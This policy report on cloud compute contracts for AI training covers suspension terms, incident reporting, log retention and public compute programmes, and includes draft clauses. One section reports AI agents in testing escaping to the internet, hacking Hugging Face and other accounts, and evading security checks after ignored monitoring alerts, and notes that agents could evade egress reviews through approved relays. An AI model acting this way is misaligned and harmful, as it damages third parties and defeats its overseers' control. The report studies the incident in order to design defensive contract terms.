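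On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, ordered an outside review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services used by Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft continued other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity.

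Smith said the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records and had not read the customer's content. His account supports the idea that a provider can investigate a customer's purpose without opening its data. But journalists, not Microsoft's own monitoring, prompted the review. An earlier review, which Microsoft described in May, had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

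The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August article, and sources said it planned to transfer them to AWS. If so, Microsoft made its decision after the most sensitive data had gone. Parler had about a day's notice and lost five weeks of service, whereas the Israeli unit had seven weeks and may have lost little. Notice gives honest customers time to save their work, but it also lets dishonest ones move theirs elsewhere.

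### When the provider gains from the decision

A provider that owns part of a customer has a financial reason not to enforce its terms against that customer. Amazon, for example, had committed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, a major AWS customer, by the end of 2024. Suppose the start-up was worth $1 billion, its provider owned 10% of it, and a long suspension would halve its value. The provider would lose $50 million on its shares, more than the price of the rental.

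A provider that competes with its customer has the opposite incentive, because it could use a minor breach to delay a rival's model. Parler claimed that AWS had favoured Twitter, another customer, but the judge found little evidence of this. Such suspicions are hard to dispel when the provider writes the rules, investigates the breach and decides the penalty.

A contract between the two companies can protect the customer from a hostile provider, but it can do little about one that is too lenient. Neither side will complain, so someone outside the deal has to see the provider's decisions. The provider could disclose its stake in the customer, assign enforcement to staff who manage neither the investment nor the sale, and record each decision not to act for an outside auditor. In the most serious cases, a public authority could make the decision, and even OpenAI's contract would require CoreWeave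 to comply.

Customers also need protection from providers that suspend access too hastily. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services at Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara. Nayara, which said it had paid for its licences, went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A start-up in the middle of a training run may not have time for a court case.

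Damages are a poor substitute for a quick appeal. AWS's agreement, for example, generally excludes liability for lost profits, the value of the customer's content and the unavailability of the service. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, including clouds, to give reasons when they suspend a customer over content that is illegal or breaks their terms. It does not require reasons for every suspension, and its rules on complaints and outside dispute settlement apply to online platforms, not to ordinary cloud hosting.

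### A draft suspension clause

The cloud provider could include the following clause in its contract with the reseller, which would pass it on to the start-up.

1. **Grounds.** The Provider may suspend the service only to stop serious harm that is happening or about to happen, to obey the law or a binding order, or because the Customer has not fixed a material breach within five business days of a notice. For unpaid and undisputed fees, the period is ten business days.
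2. **Decision.** A named senior employee shall decide. This person shall not manage sales to the Customer, any investment in it or any competing AI product. The Provider shall give written reasons and identify the term and the evidence, unless the law forbids this.
3. **Scope.** The Provider shall suspend the smallest part of the service that deals with the problem. It shall let the Customer save the model's state first, for up to one hour, unless the delay would allow serious harm or break the law.
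4. **Saved states.** The Customer may copy its checkpoints during a suspension and for 30 days after termination. If the law forbids this, or the copy itself would cause serious harm, the Provider shall keep the checkpoints sealed until a court or the reviewer decides what should happen to them.
5. **Review.** The parties shall appoint an independent reviewer before the rental begins. The reviewer shall decide an appeal within 48 hours, on any day of the week. Both parties shall follow the decision unless a court or a binding order requires otherwise.
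6. **Payment.** If the reviewer finds that the Provider had no ground for the suspension or stopped too much, the Provider shall refund the lost time. Otherwise the Customer shall pay for it.
7. **Termination.** The Provider may terminate if the ground still exists after 14 days or if the Customer cannot remedy it. It shall try to rent the chips to someone else and refund any unused rent that exceeds its loss.
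8. **Reseller.** The Reseller may suspend the Customer only for fees that the Customer owes it, or on the Provider's instruction. If the Reseller stops paying the Provider, the service shall continue for as long as the Customer pays the Provider directly.

Suppose the provider learns on day 40 that the start-up has not cancelled the accounts of two former employees. It would send a notice, and the start-up could fix the problem the same day without stopping the run. If someone were using one of those accounts to copy the model, the provider could block the account immediately. It would need evidence of a wider break-in before it could stop all 8,192 chips.

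Even with the 48-hour limit, a mistaken suspension could waste about $983,000 in rent, which the provider would have to refund. Providers may object that the refund will make them hesitate in an emergency. They could cap what they owe at the rent for the lost time, excluding the much larger cost of releasing a model late. The start-up should accept that cap, because a provider that feared unlimited damages might leave an intruder on the cluster.

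Paragraph 4 will be the hardest to agree on. A start-up that broke a payment term should be able to take its checkpoints and finish training elsewhere. But if a customer's hidden parent is a restricted company, handing over the checkpoints would give the parent most of what it wanted. The provider may have no legal ground for keeping them, because BIS removed its control on model weights when it rescinded the Diffusion Rule. The contract could cover this case explicitly and require the provider to hold the checkpoints until BIS has had ten business days to respond.

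## Incident response: who must tell whom, and how fast

An incident clause sets out who must report what, to whom and by when. A provider can cut off an intruder only if it notices the break-in or somebody reports it. The customer often knows first, because it can see its own logins and model. But if a rented machine attacks another company's servers, that company may know before the provider or the customer does, and not know whom to call.

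### Four kinds of incident

Research organisations define incidents broadly. REFEDS's *eduGAIN Security Incident Response Handbook* counts any "suspected or confirmed violation" of a security policy, even an unwritten one, so a university has to report a strange login before it knows whether the intruder took anything. *Internet2 Trust and Identity Services Security Incident Handling Framework* (Roy, 2021) also includes imminent threats and breaches of an acceptable use policy. The duties apply to services as well as universities. Under InCommon's procedure, a service causes an incident if it misuses the personal details it receives.

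Neither definition mentions AI models. A contract for a large training run could cover four kinds of incident, which ordinary cloud terms address unevenly:

| Incident | Example on the start-up's cluster | Ordinary cloud terms |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | A thief logs in with an engineer's key | Google requires prompt notice of unauthorised use; AWS holds the customer responsible for it |
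| Stolen model weights | An intruder copies the half-trained model | Usually no specific term |
| Forbidden use | An employee mines cryptocurrency | Lists of banned uses |
| Harm to outsiders by a system in training or testing | An AI agent breaks into another company's server during a test | Bans on attacking computers, but usually no term for harm that nobody intended |

Providers also promise to tell customers about some incidents, but usually only when the provider's own security has failed. Google's data processing terms work this way, and so do AWS's, which cover only personal data. If a thief used an engineer's key to copy the start-up's model, the provider's security would have worked as designed, so neither promise would clearly apply, even if the provider saw a 1.4-terabyte checkpoint leave the cluster.

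Acceptable use policies are mainly about what people choose to do, so they are poorly suited to harm caused by an AI system. A ban on attacking computers probably covers an AI agent that breaks into a server on its own initiative, since the customer is responsible for everything done under its account. But the ban does not require the customer to warn the server's owner.

### From report to closure in research computing

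Suppose a university discovers that a thief is using a researcher's password on computers elsewhere. Under REFEDS's handbook, the university first blocks the account to contain the incident. It also preserves the evidence and records the time of each action.

The university then has one local working day to report to its federation's operator. The operator has a second to tell eduGAIN's security team, which has a third to make sure the other affected sites know. If everyone used the full time, the last site would hear on Wednesday. The university should also help warn those sites, but the handbook sets no separate deadline. HIFIS's *Security Incident Response Procedure*, for Germany's Helmholtz research centres, is faster because it requires a "heads-up" to every affected participant within one working day.

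A useful warning includes indicators of compromise, such as the name of a malicious file, so that other sites can search for the same intruder. GÉANT's *Security Incident Response Procedure*, a template for research infrastructures, requires these indicators in the first warning and in later updates. REFEDS also recommends that each update give the time of the next one.

Internet2 promises to deal with a report within 24 hours, but outside US business hours its staff may not hear of it for 12 hours. A lead sorts incidents into three classes. "Normal" incidents do not affect critical systems and go to ordinary staff. "Escalations" affect systems in use, and "emergencies" threaten safety, critical controls or the ability to provide the service. Only the executive sponsor, typically a vice-president, can formally declare an incident.

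Both procedures use the colour labels of the Traffic Light Protocol:

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people in the original exchange |
| Amber | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Green | Peers and partners in the same field, but not the public |
| White | Anyone |

The sender normally chooses the label. If a computing centre marks a list of the intruder's files red, the recipients cannot pass it on to the next likely victim.

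Internet2 keeps all its information about an incident, including logs, for seven years. It prepares the material at its lawyers' request, probably so it can claim legal privilege in a lawsuit. That may make the material harder to share with other sites.

An incident at Internet2 closes when the executive sponsor decides that staff have handled it properly and the threat is over. TeraGrid, a former US network of research supercomputers, had a more concrete test: the user created new credentials, then the site that found the problem restored the account and told the other sites they could do the same, according to the Big Ten Academic Alliance's *Federated Security Incident Response*. REFEDS also asks for a report to be sent, within a month of the incident's resolution, to every organisation in the affected federations that has declared Sirtfi compliance.

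All of the handbook's duties are best-effort, and an organisation's own rules prevail if they conflict. Automatic alerts could make warnings less dependent on people, but REFEDS dropped that idea because of the effort involved. It also thought the commercial systems universities increasingly use were unlikely to be modified to take part.

### How word spread in May 2020

In May 2020, intruders broke into supercomputers in several European countries. They appear to have used stolen SSH keys, which are files that let a researcher log in remotely without typing the account's password. A researcher's account often also lists the other machines that person uses, so intruders who broke into one account could learn which machines to try next.

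ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, went offline on 11 May. Five German supercomputers shut down the same day, according to BBC's *Europe's supercomputers hijacked by attackers for crypto mining*, and others followed in Germany, Switzerland and reportedly Barcelona. Recovery took between nine days and more than two weeks at these four sites:

| Site | Offline | Back in service |
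|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | 11 May | 21 May |
| Balena, University of Bath | 13 May | 22 May |
| CSCS, Switzerland | 14 May | By 27 May |
| LRZ, near Munich | Mid-May | After 1 June |

ARCHER's first warning came through a supplier. Davenport (2026), who led the response at Bath, says in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* that Jülich, a German research centre, told the German branch of the computer maker Cray, which told the British branch, which told ARCHER. Simpson, Whiting and colleagues (2020), in *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*, likewise say that Cray recognised traces of an attack that another site had warned it about. A supplier with many customers, such as a cloud provider, can connect events that each customer sees separately.

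Bath got the news quickly but took longer to act on it. Its computing manager forwarded an email about ARCHER at 23:23 on 11 May, with what Davenport calls a weak subject line. A team formed the next afternoon, and Davenport authorised a block on outgoing access at 18:07. The following morning he found that the mail system had marked all the incident emails as spam. Bath took Balena offline at 15:27 on 13 May, 40 hours after the forwarded email. An email listing the intruders' files arrived eight and a half hours later.

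According to Davenport, universities without a link to one of the UK's regional supercomputers were much worse off because the regional centres kept information to themselves. Communication was also poor within Bath, where the pro-vice-chancellor for research asked for an update on 19 May after hearing a rumour.

The eduGAIN procedure would probably not have helped much. SSH keys can bypass federated logins, so a home organisation may not see a thief using a stolen key. Even if the procedure had applied, its three one-day limits would have let news of an incident found on 11 May arrive on 14 May, after Bath had shut Balena down.

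Some sites contained the attack without stopping all work. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reports that ARCHER blocked logins and new jobs but let queued jobs run. LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020) describes a similar arrangement. The start-up's provider could also block logins and outgoing traffic while training continued, if nobody had tampered with the training software. Leaving all 8,192 chips idle for ten days would instead cost the start-up $4.9 million.

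Restoring access also created work for users. ARCHER made everyone reset their password and upload a new key, and self-service requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May. It then required both at each login. LRZ planned to reopen only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. at first, so that staff could watch for intruders. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record that Isambard, a regional machine, also went offline and reset its passwords, although its staff had found no evidence of a break-in.

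The intruders' aim remains uncertain. Researchers at EGI reported cryptocurrency mining at academic data centres. But in The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020), a University of Edinburgh spokesman denies that the ARCHER incident was related to mining. Davenport suspects the mining was camouflage, and says that six years later, people without access to classified information still don't know how the attack worked. A reporting deadline that began only when the victim knew the cause might never have started for these sites.

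### Deadlines in contracts and law

Commercial terms, such as Google's on unauthorised use, tend to say "promptly" instead of giving a number of hours. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a cloud provider that handles personal data for a customer must report a breach of those data to the customer "without undue delay". Reports to governments more often have fixed deadlines:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
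|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that have signed it, for models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
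| GDPR | Organisations that control personal data | 72 hours |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Cloud providers, among others | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, one month for a final report |

Under SB 53, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and, under certain conditions, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The start-up's training run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations is too small for SB 53 to apply, so the law would not require a report if someone stole the finished model.

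The start-up's run exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk. Developers of models above that threshold must report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the code of practice, this means within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of weights), ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the Act's duties begin only when the developer places a model on the market. The start-up might therefore owe the EU no report while it was still training.

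Reports under these AI laws go to governments. The laws do not generally require developers to tell their compute provider, which could block access to the machines, or the company that an AI system has attacked. A contract can require developers to notify both.

### How long to keep logs

Discovering an intrusion late is useful only if the records still exist. LRZ's director said the first hacks dated from the beginning of 2020, about four months before the shutdowns. A centre that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the records of those attacks. AWS keeps a basic history of actions in a customer's account for 90 days by default, and customers can store copies for longer.

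A short rental makes it harder to retain logs. If the provider wipes the start-up's machines on day 91, any logs stored only on those machines are lost, so the start-up's self-assessment requires it to keep logs outside the cluster. The provider also needs to keep its own traffic records, because an intruder who controls the start-up's machines could alter the start-up's records.

Ordinary logs and incident records need different retention periods. Internet2 keeps incident records for seven years, but keeping every network record that long would be expensive and create a large store of sensitive information. The start-up could keep ordinary logs for about six months after the rental and keep only those connected with an incident for longer. The EU code of practice requires developers to keep incident documents for at least five years.

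Companies should also decide in advance how they will analyze their logs after an attack. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events from the July 2026 attack on the company (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the attack commands in the logs, so it used an open model on its own machines.

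### Two incidents in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, having already reported it to law enforcement, but did not yet know who was responsible. Nolan (2026) reports in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* that OpenAI's staff found evidence in their own logs over the weekend of 18 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and disclosed its agents' role the next day.

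According to The Next Web, an internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI later accepted that some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response.

The agents used an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud compute provider for AI work. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says that the customer had let anyone on the internet run code in its application and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. Providers usually promise to report failures of their own security, and that promise would not have required Modal to report anything. The note does not say when Modal learned of the misuse or mention any notice to Hugging Face. Modal confirmed its customer's involvement on 28 July, 15 days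 after the attack ended, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) says its models also got into four accounts on four other services and that it is notifying the service owners directly. OpenAI describes logins with exposed credentials, but Modal describes an application that required no login, so Modal's customer may not be one of the four.

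It is unclear whether SB 53 would have required a report. Nobody was physically hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report mainly if the agents' evasion of security checks met the law's conditions on deception. In that case, the 15-day deadline would have been 2 August, counting from 18 July. If the alert of 27 June counted as discovery, the deadline would have been 12 July, the second day of the attack. EU law may not have covered the internal research model that did most of the work, because OpenAI never put it on the market. The law may apply differently to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, because OpenAI describes only the other model as pre-release.

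Notice took much longer in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access occurred on 18 June 2026, and the government was told 84 days later, on 10 September. The dates do not show when anyone first noticed the access or whether it involved rented machines, so it is unclear whether a compute provider had a role or a duty to report.

If AWS's default history had been the only record, the entries for 18 June would have disappeared six days after the government heard. A 90-day rental that began on 1 May would have ended on 29 July, before the government heard.

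### A draft incident clause

Like the earlier draft clauses, this one would reach the start-up through the reseller.

1. **Incidents.** An incident is any known or suspected case in which someone obtains or uses credentials for the machines without permission, someone gains access to the model's weights without permission, or anyone uses the machines for a forbidden purpose. It is also an incident if a system that the Customer is training, testing or running enters, damages or disrupts someone else's computer without permission, or gets past the limits that the Customer has set for it.
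2. **Notice.** If the Customer or the Provider suspects an incident, it shall telephone the other's security contact within four hours, whoever's security has failed. It shall send the Reseller a copy of the notice. The Provider shall not suspend the service merely because the Customer has reported an incident that it has contained.
3. **Outsiders.** The Customer shall warn any outsider that the incident may have harmed within 24 hours of first suspecting it. If the Customer does not or cannot do so, the Provider shall use its own records to identify and warn the outsider. A warning is not an admission of liability.
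4. **Complaints.** If an outsider reports an attack from the Provider's network, the Provider shall pass the report to the Customer within four hours. It shall keep the related records and help the outsider to trace the attack, as far as the law allows.
5. **Daily review.** The Customer shall check its systems' outgoing connections every day against a list of approved destinations. If staff decide to continue a test after an alert, they shall record the reason and tell the Customer's security contact.
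6. **Containment.** The Customer shall contain the incident, preserve the evidence and record the time of each action. The parties shall block logins or outgoing traffic before they stop the chips, if that is enough to prevent further harm.
7. **Updates.** The Customer shall report progress to the Provider and any affected outsider every day until it has contained the incident, and shall send them a final report within 30 days after that.
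8. **Records.** The Customer and the Provider shall each keep login and network records for 183 days after the rental ends, and records of an incident for seven years.
9. **Confidentiality.** The parties shall use the Traffic Light Protocol, but no label may delay a warning to an outsider or a report that the law requires.
10. **Compensation.** If the Customer's system harms an outsider, the Customer shall pay the outsider's reasonable costs of investigation and repair, up to an agreed limit. The outsider may enforce this paragraph directly.

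The last paragraph matters because an outsider has no contract with the start-up. The outsider might still be able to sue, but would probably have to prove that the start-up was careless. The start-up may need insurance, because a young company could spend its money on renting compute and have little left to compensate a victim.

The start-up may object to reporting every escape from a test, since a report could reveal what its model can do. But it can limit the first notice to the machines involved, the time and the possible effect on others. The provider can block a connection without the test questions or the model's answers.

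### The clause against the two timelines

Suppose the start-up had been the developer in each case and had rented the machines under this clause. The result depends on when the start-up first suspected something:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Actual notice | 20 July, to Hugging Face | 10 September, to the government |
| Latest warning if the daily review found the access | 13 July | 20 June |
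| Latest warning if the start-up noticed only later | 19 or 20 July | One day after it noticed |

A daily review would have brought the warning to Hugging Face forward by a week if it had worked, but agents could pass the review by sending their traffic through an approved service. Without the review, the 24-hour limit would have brought the warning forward by at most a day, because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within about two days of finding the evidence. For Medicare, the clause could have saved up to 82 days or almost no time.

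The duty to report escapes would have applied before the duty to warn victims. The provider would have received a call in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and another on 27 June. The clause would not have forced the start-up to stop the test, and an overworked security team might have filed both notices and done nothing. But the provider could have blocked the route to the internet without shutting down the chips.

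Paragraph 4 would have given Hugging Face another way to trace the attack. Hugging Face could have complained to Modal as soon as it saw connections from Modal's network. If Modal had accepted the same duties, it would have told its customer within four hours and kept the traffic records. Those records might have led back to OpenAI before 18 July, unless the agents had passed through another relay first.

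## Publicly funded AI computers that also serve companies

Research centres can keep their terms short because, in most cases, an employer vouches for each user, reviewers judge the project before anyone gets access, and the computing time is free, so the centre can withdraw it without owing a refund. Governments now let companies use AI supercomputers too. A start-up that uses one to train a model for sale may have to sign terms written for universities.

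Three large programmes offer publicly funded AI computing that companies can also use. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot that the National Science Foundation launched in January 2024, gives researchers access to computers, data and AI tools from public bodies and companies. EuroHPC, an EU body that buys supercomputers together with European countries, runs AI Factories, which offer computing time and technical support. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) includes the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge.

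### Who may apply

NAIRR accepts start-ups and small businesses only if they have federal grants. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, applicants must be based in the US, belong to a US-based institution and apply from an institutional email address. Individual computers may have further eligibility rules.

In Europe, small and medium-sized AI companies can use the AI Factories for free. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) allows up to 30% of EuroHPC's access time to be used for industrial innovation. Applicants must be in an EU member state or a country associated with certain EU programmes. Other industrial users can pay for their time, according to *Access calls for AI Factories*, a guide from LUMI, one of the EuroHPC supercomputers.

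UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, has a Rapid Access route for small and medium-sized businesses on the UK company register (UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*). Sovereign AI, a government fund for AI companies, offers start-ups larger amounts of compute, and its *Offer Beyond Investment* requires "substantive" AI research and development in the UK.

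These conditions depend on where a company works or is registered, whereas the US rule on remote access depends on where the company's ultimate parent is headquartered. A British subsidiary of a Shanghai company could meet the registration condition and apply for Rapid Access, though other checks may stop it. UKRI looks for concerns in the compliance information that applicants submit, and Sovereign AI carries out due diligence on companies that receive computing time.

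The University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, as they stood in April 2026, add that special UK rules control the use of its machines by nationals of certain countries. They also make the user's employer "wholly responsible" for complying with UK and US export controls. This clause may help Bristol recover its losses, but it can't transfer Bristol's own legal duties to the employer. If section 744.24 applied to Isambard-AI, Bristol would still need a licence once it knew a restricted company was using too much of the machine.

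A start-up's owner can also change after the check. Users warrant that their due-diligence answers are accurate, and UKRI's grant requires Bristol to report changes in its own ownership that affect its eligibility. But this clause does not require Bristol to tell UKRI if someone buys the start-up.

### How much computing a company can get

The table lists the main European and British routes. The last column shows how long the largest award would last if the start-up ran its 8,192 chips.

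| Route | GPU hours | Period | Review | Time on 8,192 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Playground | Small amounts | 1–3 months | Eligibility and technical check, 2 working days | – |
| EU Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 | Up to 3 months | Approval within 4 working days | 6 hours |
| EU Large Scale | Over 50,000 | Up to 1 year | Panel of experts | – |
| UK Rapid Access | 20,000 | 3 months | Light check by programme staff | 2.4 hours |
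| UK Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million | – | Due diligence and four criteria | 5 days |
| UK AI open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Other applicants, then a partial lottery | 7 days |

The European figures come from EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* and *AI Factories Access Calls*. *AI open access call* (2026) describes the last British route, which closed to applications in July. NAIRR projects last 12 months.

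Every fixed cap in the table is far below the 17.7 million chip-hours that the start-up wants to rent, and Isambard-AI has only 5,448 chips. Suppose instead that the start-up is registered in the UK and wants a million free chip-hours to train a smaller model. That would run 512 chips for 81 days. If those chips perform like H100s at 40% utilisation, they would complete about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is enough for such a model.

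It would have many competitors. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, requesting over 67 million GPU hours in total. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, even if every chip ran constantly and nobody else used it.

### A ban on commercial use

UKRI's Rapid Access route supports companies that are developing AI products "prior to market launch", and Isambard-AI is one of the two machines they can use. According to STFC's *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), UKRI decides who gets time on Isambard-AI, but users must also accept Bristol's terms. Those terms forbid "any commercial use" and research for "private or commercial consumption or gain", and they require users to share useful results with the public. On a plain reading, a start-up would break these terms if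 it trained a model on Isambard-AI and then sold access to it.

This ban comes from the grant for Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* reproduces the grant's conditions, which include "No commercial use", and a flow-down clause forbids users to do anything that would put Bristol in breach. The conditions still refer to the Frontier Model Taskforce, an old name for the AI Safety Institute, so they probably predate the access routes for companies.

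UKRI can presumably waive a condition of its own grant, and the award terms it sends to successful companies may do so. Bristol could still enforce its own contract, so the start-up should get written permission from both. The permission should specify what the start-up has to share, because "useful results" could mean a research paper or the model itself, and sharing the model would leave the start-up with little to sell.

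EuroHPC has largely avoided this conflict by separating its users. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, any European organisation can apply to do open science, with openly available results. The industrial track is for "innovation purposes". EuroHPC JU says industrial users generally still have to credit the machine in related publications, contribute to events that publicise the results, and submit a final report.

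In 2024, the NAIRR Pilot asked projects for progress reports of only about two paragraphs after one month and after three months, followed by a final report (*NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*). It also published each project's title and abstract, so a start-up would have had to keep any confidential plans out of both.

### Credits for a commercial cloud

A public programme can also pay for time on a commercial cloud. In July 2026 the UK government invited small and medium-sized companies to apply for up to £400,000 of cloud credits per project and planned to choose about 20 projects (*Cloud access call* (2026)). At the assumed $2.50 per chip-hour and $1.33 to the pound, £400,000 buys about 213,000 chip-hours, enough to run 64 chips for more than four months.

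Applicants name their preferred cloud, and the Hartree Centre, a public computing centre, allocates the credits. Users must follow "system operating procedures" or face civil and criminal liability "up to and including imprisonment". A contract can't create a crime, so the warning about imprisonment presumably refers to acts that are already illegal, such as breaking into a computer.

The call does not settle whose terms govern the cloud account or who may suspend it. As with a reseller, much depends on who opens the account:

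| | Start-up opens the account | Hartree Centre opens the account |
|---|---|---|
| Terms that bind the start-up | The cloud provider's and the award's | The award's, plus any that the provider requires Hartree to pass on |
| Who can stop the machines | The provider | The provider or Hartree |
| What Hartree can do about a breach | Withdraw unspent credits | Close the start-up's access |
| Who receives abuse notices | The start-up | Hartree |
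| When the credits run out | The start-up may have to pay | Hartree decides whether to continue |

The provider's contract still applies when a credit pays the bill. If the start-up opened its own AWS account, AWS could suspend the account for a security risk even if the government was happy with the project. The government might also withdraw the credits because the start-up had changed its plans, and AWS could then keep the machines running and bill the start-up.

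In either arrangement, the cloud provider can measure the work but may never see the proposal the government approved. Programme staff know the approved purpose but may see only the bills. The UK plans surveys and interviews about the pilot, but the government department in charge will receive only aggregated, anonymous information unless a company gives permission, so it is unlikely to learn from them that one company has dropped its drug-discovery project to train a chatbot.

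The programme could send the provider a short statement of each project's purpose and ask for the project's monthly total of chip-hours. Its contract should also require the provider to give notice of any suspension, so that Hartree can help an honest company or stop paying for a dishonest one.

NAIRR needs clear answers to the same questions because it relies heavily on companies. More than 25 private partners have taken part, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. Microsoft, one of the partners, repeats NAIRR's rule on who is eligible for an award. Users also need to know who can cut off their service afterwards.

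### When the founder is also the employer

Bristol's contract is with the user's employer. The person who accepts the terms warrants that they have the authority to accept them, and may create further accounts only for employees of organisations named on the grant award. UKRI requires a project lead's contract with the company to outlast the project. On paper, a start-up can meet these requirements as easily as a university.

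A university is separate from the researcher it vouches for and can discipline her. It has a reason to do so, because many of its other staff need access to the same machines. At a start-up, however, the project lead may be the founder, who then vouches for herself. NAIRR's requirement for an institutional email address does not help much, because a new company can set one up within minutes.

Bristol's terms require the employer to cover claims that outsiders bring over its use of the machine. A university could probably afford this, but a start-up might not.

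NAIRR's grant requirement partly substitutes for an independent employer. Before a start-up can apply, a federal agency must have judged it fit to receive public money, and the start-up risks its standing with that agency if it misuses the computer. But the agency may have decided a year earlier and for quite different work, so NAIRR would still need to ask who owns the company now.

### Judging a company's project in advance

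Review before access is more likely than other conditions to be kept when the user is a company, although the review can be brief. For Rapid Access, one member of the programme's staff checks whether the project is within AIRR's scope, whether AIRR would add value and whether the compliance information raises concerns. UKRI aims to provide access within two weeks of an application. In November 2025 its limit was two months (UKRI, 2025). A quick check seems reasonable for 20,000 hours, worth about $50,000 at the assumed price, but would be a weak basis for lending out a million hours.

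Larger projects get closer scrutiny, which can conflict with commercial secrecy. In the AI open access call, applicants had to review up to five other proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline lost their chance of an award. The organisers assigned reviewers proposals from a different pool than their own so that nobody could gain by marking down a rival, but a reviewer could still learn what another company was planning.

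The top proposals had priority, and the organisers could choose partly at random among proposals that were good enough. A lottery does not undermine the review as long as every winner has passed the review. However, it makes rejection weaker evidence of a poor project, because a start-up with a good enough proposal can still lose the draw.

Reviewers do not always assess the most important safety risks. Sovereign AI judges projects on their strategic relevance to the UK, route to growth, technical quality and need for computing. A dangerous model could score well on all four, although the fund's due diligence might raise concerns. The open access call also scored how applicants would manage ethical issues, which gave reviewers a reason to ask about misuse.

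During the project, Bristol limits users to the work described in their approved proposal and can request information about their software, data and results to verify compliance. The start-up would have to reveal more than under the draft purpose clause, which forbids the provider from reading the start-up's training data or model.

UKRI's Innovator route, which closed in January 2026, also required teams with no previous AIRR award to prove in the first month of a project that their plans were feasible before they received all their hours. A commercial provider could do the same by offering a small trial cluster before giving a customer access to 8,192 chips.

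### Free computing that costs the company money

Companies pay nothing for computing time on AIRR, but UK subsidy rules require them to pay for the rest of the project. Under the open access call, free computing could make up at most 45% of the cost of "experimental development" at a small company, or 35% at a medium-sized one. The limits were 70% for feasibility studies and 60% for industrial research. Companies had to declare their project costs and any earlier subsidies so that UKRI could apply the limits.

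Training a model for sale would probably count as experimental development. If the government valued a million hours at $2.5 million, the whole project would have to cost at least $5.6 million. The start-up would have to spend about $3.1 million of its own money on staff and other expenses.

Bristol can still withdraw access without a refund. It may suspend a user who seems to be breaking its terms and discuss the matter with the project's leader. It may end access after a material breach or if the user's work threatens security. Its terms exclude liability for lost profits and generally cap any other claim at £1,000. If Bristol ended the project halfway, the start-up could already have spent about $1.5 million of its own money. A university researcher would lose the same computing time but would normally keep her salary, so the start-up needs a quick appeal more than she does.

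The government can also pause a project to make room for urgent national needs. The start-up would lose less than it would from a suspension on a commercial cloud, because AIRR allocates a number of hours rather than a block of days, so unused hours remain available. The government also promises to help reschedule the work.

The start-up needs to keep its own copy of its checkpoints, as it would on a commercial cloud. Bristol does not back up users' data, and the NAIRR Pilot provides storage only for the length of the project, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

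A government that invests in the companies it helps may be reluctant to withdraw their access, just as a cloud provider may be when it owns part of a customer. DIGIT reports that the Sovereign AI fund obtained a right of first refusal on future investment in some of the first six start-ups to receive AIRR time, which gives it a chance to invest before others do. Bristol does not manage the fund and can suspend users itself, but it depends on public money to run Isambard-AI.

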